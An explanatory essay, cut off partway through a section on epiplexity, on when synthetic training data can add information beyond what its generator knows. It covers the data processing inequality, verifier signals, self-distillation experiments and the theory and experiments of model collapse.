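# When synthetic training data adds information beyond what its generator already knows

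## The question, the terms and the information limit

Synthetic data are training examples, labels, ratings or reasoning traces produced by a model or an automated pipeline, where a person would once have written them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now rely heavily on such data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives two reasons: the supply of good human text may be close to its practical limit, and long reasoning tasks need feedback and checking that ordinary text does not contain. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2024) counted more than 1,000 datasets labelled "synthetic" on the sharing platform Hugging Face in September 2024.

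The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. A language model's output is a heavily processed form of its training data, so the theorem seems to imply that a second model can learn nothing from this output that the first one lacked. In a newsletter post on the problem, dblalock asked whether generated training data are "a nearly-free-lunch or an illusion" and gave evidence for both answers. A small code-writing model came close to the best results of its day after training on text that GPT-3.5 had partly written. Other models picked up the form of a stronger model's answers without its capabilities, and models that trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer parts of what they had learned, an effect called model collapse.

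A recent result is the hardest to reconcile with a naive reading of the theorem. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They then trained the model further on these solutions without running them or comparing them with correct ones. Its first-try success rate on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

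### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training starts with random parameters and a huge body of text. At each position, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it in the answer. The first and longest run of this kind is called pretraining.

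To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Two settings, temperature and truncation, change these probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while one above 1 raises the chance of unlikely tokens. Truncation removes the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the ten most likely.

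Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a finished answer, and the model being trained, called the student, learns to reproduce the answer. Training on answers written by another model is called distillation. The model that wrote the answers is the generator. It is usually stronger than the student, but the two can be the same model, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

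Other methods use a verifier, which is a program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores the generator's output. In rejection sampling, the generator writes many candidates and the student trains only on those that pass. If π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and a(x,y) is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, the training answers follow a distribution proportional to π(y|x)·a(x,y). In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying finished answers. A reward function scores each attempt, and the update moves the parameters in proportion to A(x,y)·∇log π(y|x). Here A, the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt, so attempts that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it become less likely. When an automatic check of the result supplies the reward,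 the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a problem right one time in ten and its tries are independent, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%. The gap between the two figures shows how much a model can do occasionally but not reliably.

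### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone sees Y.

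Mutual information is the difference between the two: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It is the average number of bits by which Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. The conditional version, I(X;S|Z), measures what S reveals about X to someone who already has Z. A chain rule connects them:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

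In words, what Y and Z together reveal about X equals what Y reveals plus whatever Z adds on top.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. Ordinary language-model training on text with distribution P amounts to reducing D(P‖Q), where Q is the model's own distribution. If a model generates its own training text at temperature 1 without truncation, P and Q are identical at the start, so the divergence is already zero and the average gradient is zero. The parameters then change only because of random variation in the finite sample. A systematic change requires something else, such as a different temperature, a filter on the samples or text from another author.

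### Three meanings of "adds information"

Much of the disagreement about synthetic data comes from people using one phrase for three different events.

The data may be *new to the student*, meaning that it holds something the student lacks and the generator has. This is distillation, and it is easy to explain. When GPT-4 writes lessons for a weaker model, dblalock notes, no new information has to be created, because GPT-4 learned from better data. Gan and Liu build a theory on this sense. They define the information gain of a synthetic dataset as the entropy of the generator's output minus the part that the prompt accounts for, and derive a bound on the student's error that a larger gain lowers. They tested the idea on Gaussian mixtures, which are toy distributions made of several bell curves. The "real" data covered only some of the true curves, while the generator had all of them plus some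 spurious ones. Synthetic data helped more when the real data missed more true curves, and less when the generator had more spurious ones. They lacked the computing resources to test the theory on actual language models, so for those it remains an untested description of what distillation should do.

*Latent in the generator.* A model's parameters may hold information that its ordinary output does not show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this for factual knowledge in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used about 1,700 questions, such as who is married to whom or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It then compared two ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones, one using only the probabilities the model assigns to its output and the other using a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier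 ranked answers better in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, so reading the activations required a little outside information, but none of it concerned the facts under test.

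Information is *absent from the generator* when the parameters do not encode it at all, such as the outcome of an experiment that nobody had run or an event later than the training text. No amount of sampling or reflection will recover it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment can only involve the latent kind, because the same model was both generator and student and there was no verifier. The data processing inequality concerns the absent kind. A report that a model "improved on synthetic data" does not by itself show which of the three occurred.

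### Why a closed loop cannot gain information

A closed loop is training in which everything the student sees derives from the generator and random numbers. Let X stand for the truth about the task: which answers are right, which programs work. Let Z be the generator's parameters, D the synthetic data it writes, and Z_next the parameters of the model that trains on D. In a closed loop these form what probability theorists call a Markov chain,

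X → Z → D → Z_next,

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The training text shaped Z, Z and a random number generator shaped D, and D shaped Z_next.

The proof needs only the chain rule, written out in two orders:

I(X; Z, D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

I(X; Z, D) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

To someone who already has Z, the data D reveal nothing more about X, so I(X;D|Z) = 0. Equating the two right-hand sides gives I(X;D) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|D), and since mutual information is never negative, I(X;D) ≤ I(X;Z). The same argument one link further along gives I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;D). Together:

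I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;D) ≤ I(X;Z).

In *Lecture 4* of an information theory course at Duke University, Xie gives the same proof and summarizes the theorem as "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

Information can therefore be lost both when the model generates data and when the next model learns from it. The first step loses nothing only if I(X;Z|D) = 0, meaning that the synthetic data contain everything about the task that the parameters do. Gekhman and colleagues' unsampled answers show that real output can fall far short of this. A fact that never appears in 1,000 samples is unlikely to reach a student trained on them.

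In practice, a student seldom starts from a blank state. If it starts from Z, then Z_next depends on both Z and D. The middle term of the inequality no longer applies, but I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;Z) still holds because D came from Z. If the student is a different model with parameters W, the upper bound on I(X;Z_next) becomes I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W). The second term is the information about X that is in the generator but not in the student, which is what distillation aims to transfer. If the two models contain different information about X, the student can end up with more than either had alone.

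Random sampling does not loosen the information limit. The random numbers R are independent of the task, so I(X; Z, R) = I(X; Z). A thousand answers sampled at high temperature have far more entropy than a single answer, but the extra bits describe the random draws. In Li and colleagues' account, randomness supplies a pool of varied candidates, and something else has to pick out the good ones.

### What an outside signal changes

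That something else is an outside signal, written S: anything in the pipeline that carries information about the task which the generator lacks. A proof checker, a test suite, fresh human data and a source document can all qualify. The next model now depends on the pair (Z, S), so the chain becomes X → (Z, S) → Z_next. The data processing inequality, which still holds in full, gives I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z, S), and the chain rule splits the right-hand side:

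I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z).

This criterion comes from Li and colleagues. The last term is the most that one round of training can add, and when it is zero the inequality reduces to the closed-loop case. For the formula to be exact, S must be the full record of the signal, which pairs each candidate with its verdict, because a learner can't learn anything from a list of passes and failures without the answers they refer to.

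The methods described earlier differ in where S enters. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has no signal beyond the dataset. In rejection sampling, S decides which candidates become training data. In RLVR, S enters the update directly through the advantage, so rejected attempts count as well as accepted ones. dblalock reached a similar conclusion with less mathematics, arguing that the filter matters more than the generating model. A reader's comment on the post noted that Impossible Distillation, a system that seemed to bootstrap itself from a weak model, had drawn on four separate models and a human definition of the task.

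Li and colleagues emphasize the stability of S because a judge that changes along with the student stops being an outside signal. They describe a case from their own unpublished work in which a judge model had to infer from a conversation what standards a reply should meet and then assess the reply, with no true standards to compare against. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the replies it judged stayed the same. They report no figures, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement.

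Stability alone is not enough to open the loop. The paper counts frozen judges and fixed references as outside signals, but the formula is stricter. If the judge is a frozen copy of the generator, its verdicts derive from Z and random numbers, so I(X;S|Z) is zero and the loop is closed. In later rounds, the frozen copy can restore what the student has forgotten since the start, but it cannot raise the total above the original I(X;Z). A judge opens the loop when it has learned from something the generator did not.

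### A worked example with 1,000 facts

If 1,000 unrelated yes/no facts are each as likely to be true as false, the truth X has an entropy of 1,000 bits. If a model always answers 700 of them correctly and is at chance on the other 300, I(X;Z) is 700 bits. The model still gets about 850 answers right, because it gets about half of the 300 right by chance.

Suppose the model answers all 1,000 questions and a student trains on its answers. For the 300 unknown facts, those answers are coin flips, independent of the truth. The student may repeat them with full confidence, but it still has only 700 bits of information and gets about 850 answers right. Drawing a hundred answers per question and taking the majority doesn't help, because the majority answer on an unknown fact is also random.

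A checker that always returns the correct verdict adds 1 bit for each unknown fact it checks, because there are two possible answers and either verdict shows which is correct. Checking one of the 700 known facts adds nothing, because I(X;S|Z) measures only information the model lacked. If the checker is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, each unknown fact adds 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits, and all 300 together add about 83 bits.

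| Training signal | Bits about the 1,000 facts | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 700 | 850 |
| The model's own answers | 700 | 850 |
| Truthful checker, 100 unknown facts | 800 | 900 |
| Truthful checker, all 300 unknown facts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checker right 80% of the time, all 300 | 783 | 940 |
| Checker wrong 80% of the time, all 300, taken at its word | 783 | 760 |

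The last three rows show that the number of bits a checker supplies does not determine the student's score. The 80% checker supplies 83 bits and a truthful checker that covers 100 facts supplies 100, yet the 80% checker produces more right answers because it gives a little information about every unknown fact. A checker that is wrong 80% of the time supplies as many bits as one that is right 80% of the time, because a student that knew about the fault could reverse every verdict. But a student that trusts the faulty checker ends up worse than before.

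Fano's inequality, which Xie's lecture also proves, gives the general link between missing information and error rate. For yes/no facts, the error rate e must satisfy h(e) ≥ H, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and H is the average remaining uncertainty per fact. With 700 of 1,000 bits, the error rate must be at least about 5% however the model answers, and the model in the example gets 15% wrong.

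The gap between 5% and 15% is of no use to this model, because the only facts it doesn't know are 300 about which it has no information. A second model gives the right answer to each of the 1,000 questions with probability 80%. Its samples are right 800 times in 1,000, a lower score than the first model's. But its parameters contain all 1,000 bits, because the more likely answer to each question is always the true one. If someone samples many answers to each question, keeps the most common one and trains the model on the results, its score rises from 800 to nearly 1,000 without any outside information.

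### Testing the criterion against experiments

Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative and do not use it to predict how many examples a pipeline needs. They also make the stronger claim that synthetic data improves a model *only* when an outside signal shapes the loop. This is a theorem if "improves" means an increase in I(X;Z), but experiments contradict it if "improves" means a higher benchmark score.

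Zhang and colleagues saw gains in all six models they tried, from 2.1 percentage points for one Qwen model to 12.9 for another. Their explanation resembles the 80% model above. At some points in a program only one token fits, yet the model leaves a little probability on many wrong ones. At other points, such as the first line of a function, several approaches are equally good. A low sampling temperature suppresses the wrong tokens at the first kind of point but also reduces useful variety at the second, and a high temperature does the reverse. Training on truncated samples drawn at a shifted temperature makes wrong tokens less likely where only one fits and keeps several options likely elsewhere. Retuning the original model's temperature did not produce the same gains, as Qwen3-30B-Instruct stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the whole sweep. Training also preserved variety, since pass@5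 on hard problems rose by 23 points, more than pass@1 did.

Some outside information did get in. The 10,000 problems came from an existing collection, from which the student could learn what kind of task matters, though not how to solve it. The search over temperature settings also used LiveCodeBench v6 scores, so the choice of settings may have added a few bits of information about the benchmark. Neither seems enough to account for 13 points.

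In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) did not even supply problems. They prompted small base models with only the marker that opens a document, collected about 5 million tokens of output, and trained the models on it without filtering it for quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although its gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked early and then shrank. Under the same protocol, LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics and got worse at code.

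Two comparisons in that study count against using the bound as a forecast. In the first, the team trained the Qwen student on an equal quantity of text from a public multilingual collection, which contains information the model did not write, and its mathematics performance stayed flat or declined. In the second, they varied the generator. The student's own text helped most, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B and then the more capable Qwen3-8B, while the LLaMA model's text often did harm. The stronger generator has more information about the task, but the student gained less from its text. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that a student benefits when the text suits what it has already learned, though they acknowledge that they did not measure the mechanism. The small GSM8K gains at temperature 1, where the average parameter update should start at zero, also still lack a good explanation.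 The models are very small, so the ranking of generators may not carry over to larger ones.

A positive value of I(X;S|Z) does not guarantee improvement either, as the bad checker in the table suggests. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows this for repeated retraining on verifier-filtered data. Early rounds help because the filter reduces noise, but in the long run the model converges on what the verifier accepts as true, so a biased verifier moves it away from the truth. The bound is an upper limit for an ideal learner that knows how reliable each signal is, whereas fine-tuning treats its examples as correct.

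The ideal learner also has unlimited computation, which a real learner lacks. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, which this section has used so far, the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, because an infinitely fast reader could decrypt them. Decryption therefore adds zero bits, even though people who have to act on the messages need it. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing as only making existing information more usable. The mathematics is the same under either description. A worked solution is similarly useful to a student that could not have derived it, even when the answer already follows from the question.

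## Model collapse: what happens when nothing new enters

The data processing inequality rules out any gain of information in a closed loop, but it doesn't determine how much information is lost. To study the loss, researchers train a model, use it to produce a dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. They call each round a generation.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) set off the current debate. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the rare outcomes in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variety.

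### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues regard finite sampling as the main cause of model collapse. Suppose a generator gives some outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000 and writes 10,000 examples. The chance that the outcome never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the next model copies the observed frequencies exactly, it gives the missing outcome a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. If this process continues long enough, it eliminates every outcome but one. Each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability.

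The second error comes from limits on what a model can represent, and unlimited samples would not remove it. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only one, the best fit puts probability in the gap between them, where real examples are scarce. On its own, this error happens only once, because the first model's output has a single peak, which the next model can represent perfectly. The third error comes from imperfect training, when the optimisation algorithm or the training objective pulls a model away from the best available fit. A more flexible model can match the true distribution more closely, but it can also copy the sampling noise more closely.

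### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

A bell curve, or Gaussian, has only two parameters, its mean and its variance σ². Suppose each generation draws n = 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average m, and the fitted variance is (1/n) Σ(x_i − m)². The sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so this formula gives too small a variance on average:

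E[σ²_next] = (1 − 1/n) σ².

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original, and after 500 it is about 0.7%. Most runs fall below this average because a few runs with unusually high variance raise it. The median variance after 100 generations is about 13% of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for this corrected version. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors shrinks in almost every run.

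The mean also drifts, since each new sample average differs slightly from the current mean. Under maximum likelihood, the steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and the expected squared drift adds up to exactly σ², the original variance. The model therefore ends as a spike, typically about one standard deviation from the true mean. With the corrected formula, the expected squared drift grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift makes the expected error in the *Nature* theorem grow to infinity. The tails do vanish, but their loss adds only a bounded amount to that error.

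### The experiment in *Nature*

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Fine-tuning on this real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

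Shumailov and colleagues then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on this output, which was the same size as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times. When they kept no real data, perplexity on real test text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they gave every generation a random 10% of the original examples, the damage was minor.

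The higher perplexity is visible in the samples. The ninth generation continued a passage about English church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some sequences that it would never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

Two features of the design make this an imperfect test of the theory. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so the method discards rare text. The prompts in every generation also came from real text, so the loop was not fully closed. Schaeffer and colleagues add that, in the preprint version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first and then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a real loss,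 but the model is still far from useless.

### Lost tails and broken scaling laws

Developers plan training runs with scaling laws, formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how lost tails affect these laws. Their simplest model memorises question–answer pairs and fails on any question it has not seen. The questions follow a power law, as word frequencies do, so the i-th most common question has a probability proportional to i^(−β). When trained on T real examples, the model has an error of roughly T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β.

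A generator that trained on T₀ real examples has missed most questions rarer than about 1 in T₀. Its output stops near rank k = T₀^(1/β), and a student trained on T of its examples has an error of roughly

T^(−c) + T₀^(−c).

Adding synthetic data shrinks only the first term. If β is 3/2, then c is 1/3. Leaving constants aside, if the generator was trained on a million examples, the student's error has a floor of about 0.01, however many synthetic examples it trains on. Training on a billion real examples would bring the error down to 0.001. Each further generation adds another T₀^(−c), so ten generations raise the floor to about 0.1.

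Truncation and low sampling temperatures shrink the tail further. Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted loss of scaling when they repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text. They also trained small networks to compute greatest common divisors. A network trained on original data kept learning new divisors as the amount of data increased, while one trained on generated data stopped learning them.

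A little real data eventually repairs this kind of damage. If a fraction p of the training set is real, the error plateaus until the set reaches about T₀/p examples, then falls again. With 1% real data, this takes 100 times T₀ examples, which include as many real examples as the generator's original training set. After that, the student learns almost entirely from the real examples. The recovery is clearest in tasks with one right answer per question and weaker where answers are probabilistic.

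### Replacing data or accumulating them

Most early work on collapse assumed that each generation's data replace all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that data on the internet accumulate instead, and compared the two cases in linear regression.

The task is to learn a vector of true weights, w*, from inputs and noisy labels. The first model fits a batch of T real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, to make the batch that the second model fits, and so on. The first model's expected squared error is v = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of weights.

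When data are replaced, model n fits labels that came from model n − 1, so it inherits all the earlier errors and adds a new one, e_n:

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up and the total is n·v.

When data accumulate, fitting all n batches together amounts to averaging the fits to the separate batches. The average over the first n − 1 batches is w_(n−1), and the fit to the new batch is w_(n−1) + e_n. The new batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so

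w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n/n.

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², and the total error becomes

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which each generation discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The terms are then 1/n instead of 1/n², so the error grows slowly but without limit. The table gives all three errors as multiples of v.

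| Generation | New data replace old | Larger synthetic sets replace old data | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no bound | no bound | 1.645 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data are real, but this original batch still prevents runaway error because every later model fits it again. No entry in the last column is below 1, so in this setting accumulation limits the harm from synthetic data but never makes the data useful.

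*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, provided that each batch is large. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the idea on language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this test were synthetic. Test loss rose over the generations when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when new data were added to the old.

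Their image experiment shows that a model can lose rare features of the data even when its average error is bounded. They trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Even when data accumulated, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

### A fixed share of bad data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They held the synthetic share of the training set fixed at p and let the total number of examples, n, grow. The synthetic labels follow the wrong weights, and c² is the average squared gap between the labels these weights give and the true ones. When n is much larger than d, the error is about

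σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term as usual. The second term arises because the learner settles on a weighted average of the true and wrong weights, which differs from the true weights by p times the gap between the two. No amount of data removes this term while p and c² stay fixed. This is the basis for the paper's widely repeated claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse.

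How much the floor matters depends on the share of data that is synthetic. Take σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1. With a synthetic share of 1%, the floor is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling error is a hundred times larger at 10,000 examples, at 0.01, and falls to the level of the floor only at a million. With half the data synthetic, the floor is 0.25, and it exceeds sampling error beyond 400 examples. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but as the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero.

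In *A Tale of Tails*, the generator gives correct answers but leaves out rare questions, so real examples can fill the gaps and allow recovery. *Strong Model Collapse* finds no such recovery because its synthetic data have wrong labels. These contradict the real labels, and a learner that cannot tell the two apart averages them.

Experiments with language models support a weaker claim than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed real and synthetic stories in the training data of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters or more. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data, and they expected it to plateau later. They also trained models of different depths on synthetic stories alone. The deeper models did better with fewer than 10 billion training tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

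### Competing definitions of collapse

The bound of π²/6 and the permanent floor are mathematically compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each model with the first one, which had only the original real data, and define collapse as error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* compares each model with one trained on the same total number of examples, all of them real, so a stable error still counts as collapse if real data would have kept reducing it. The synthetic labels also differ in quality. In the accumulation model, they improve as the first batch grows, because a larger batch produces a better generator, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* they stay equally wrong however large the dataset becomes.

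| Work | What the student trains on | Standard of comparison | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Mostly the latest model's output | The original distribution | Tails vanish, then variety |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All data so far | The first model | Error grows without limit |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, *A Tale of Tails* | Output with a cut or thinned tail | The scaling law for real data | Extra data stop helping |
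| Dohmatob and colleagues, *Strong Model Collapse* | A fixed mix of real and synthetic data | The same amount of data, all real | Error levels off too high |

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error was bounded. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors had also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation paper, so they are not neutral, but the difference in definitions is easy to check.

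### Newer theory: smooth models and single data points

The accumulation results left open what happens in more general models as the real share approaches zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, NeurIPS 2025) studies models repeatedly fitted by maximum likelihood to accumulating data. It proves that the parameters stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the truth, where n is the number of samples added per generation. The required n grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations, so a moderate n is enough for a very large number of generations.

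The proof requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir show that without it, a model can fit real data very well and still collapse in the next generation, even if all the real data are kept. In their example, the true data lie between 0 and 1. The first fitted model gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3, and there is a fixed chance, however large n is, that one of its samples lands there. The model family also contains extremely narrow spikes. A spike on the stray point raises the likelihood so much that the maximum likelihood fit jumps to a very different distribution. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that keeping the real data always prevents collapse.

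*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) returns to the case where new data replace old, this time for exponential families, a class that includes Gaussians, coin flips and many other standard distributions. A maximum likelihood fit in such a family reproduces certain averages of the sample. The expected value of each average in the next generation equals its current value, so each average is a martingale. A martingale with a limited range must eventually settle, and here it can settle only where the samples no longer vary. A coin model repeatedly refitted to 100 of its own flips ends at all heads or all tails, and its expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, as the Gaussian's does.

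One outside data point in each round can prevent collapse, even when synthetic samples vastly outnumber it. The synthetic samples pull the model in no particular direction, while the outside point keeps pulling it towards the truth. The model keeps its variety, but it can still lose nearly everything it learned from a larger original dataset. For example, take a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, with a true mean of 10 and one real observation per round. Under the formula in *Lost in Retraining*, the fitted mean fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is only as precise as an estimate from two real observations.

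A prior, which is a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse in the sense of lost variety. The model's long-run behaviour then depends only on the prior and not on the original data, so a model can keep its variety and still lose all its information about the world. Some priors don't preserve variety either. With an exponential prior and no outside data, the Poisson model still shrinks to zero.

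Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect of a single outside data point on collapse depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), was less careful and stated that one such point prevents collapse "in all cases".

### How far the results carry to language models

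Language models differ from these mathematical models in important ways. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics allows for. They have seen similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but according to King's College London, they have yet to test their principles on larger and more complex models.

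Studies also differ in their generation settings. Most of the reassuring theorems assume that samples follow the model's own probabilities. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) analyses sampling at a shifted temperature and finds that information in the original data eventually disappears, even if those data stay in the training set. That result applies as the number of model generations approaches infinity. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' much shorter runs, accumulating data still prevented collapse at a temperature of 0.3.

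The speed of collapse matters as much as its end state. In the model where outcomes disappear one by one, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the time to total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With web-scale data, developers could train trillions of successive models before total collapse. Rare outcomes can vanish much sooner. An outcome expected once per dataset has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

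Schaeffer and colleagues also list how actual pretraining differs from the laboratory loop. Developers keep old data, add new human text, improve their filters and use larger datasets over time. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much or how fast.

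These studies demonstrate model collapse in small models and in loops built for the purpose, not in deployed language models. Deployed models have generally improved, which is evidence against catastrophic collapse but weak evidence about the tails, because a model can improve on average while forgetting rare facts or uncommon ways of writing. Bland or repetitive chatbot output doesn't prove collapse either, since fine-tuning and cautious sampling settings can also narrow what a model writes. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow successive models with known training data and test them on rare material.

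## What computation alone can add

The 1,000 facts in the earlier example were unrelated, so the model could not derive the 300 it lacked from anything it had learned. For many other questions, the known information does help determine the answer. For example, the product of two primes determines both of them, but if they are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in reasonable time. Like the plain text of the intercepted messages described earlier, the factors add 0 bits by Shannon's measure, but a reader with limited computing power can still learn something from them.

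A program can use this gap without any outside signal. It picks two primes at random, multiplies them in a fraction of a second, and writes down the product followed by its factors. The student then has the answer to a factoring problem it could not have solved.

Processing can also make information usable to a learner that could not otherwise use it. Anyone who knows how an image's pixels were shuffled can put them back, but many image networks rely on neighbouring pixels and do badly on the shuffled version. *Restoring Task-Relevant Information in Synthetic Data* demonstrates this on a small scale. Shuffling sharply reduced the information that an image classifier could use, and a second network that partly undid the damage recovered much of the lost performance.

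### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They start from a two-part code. To send someone a dataset X, the sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and then the extra bits needed to pick out the actual one. The expected total length is

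|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The program must run within a time limit T. If P* is the program with the smallest total, then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

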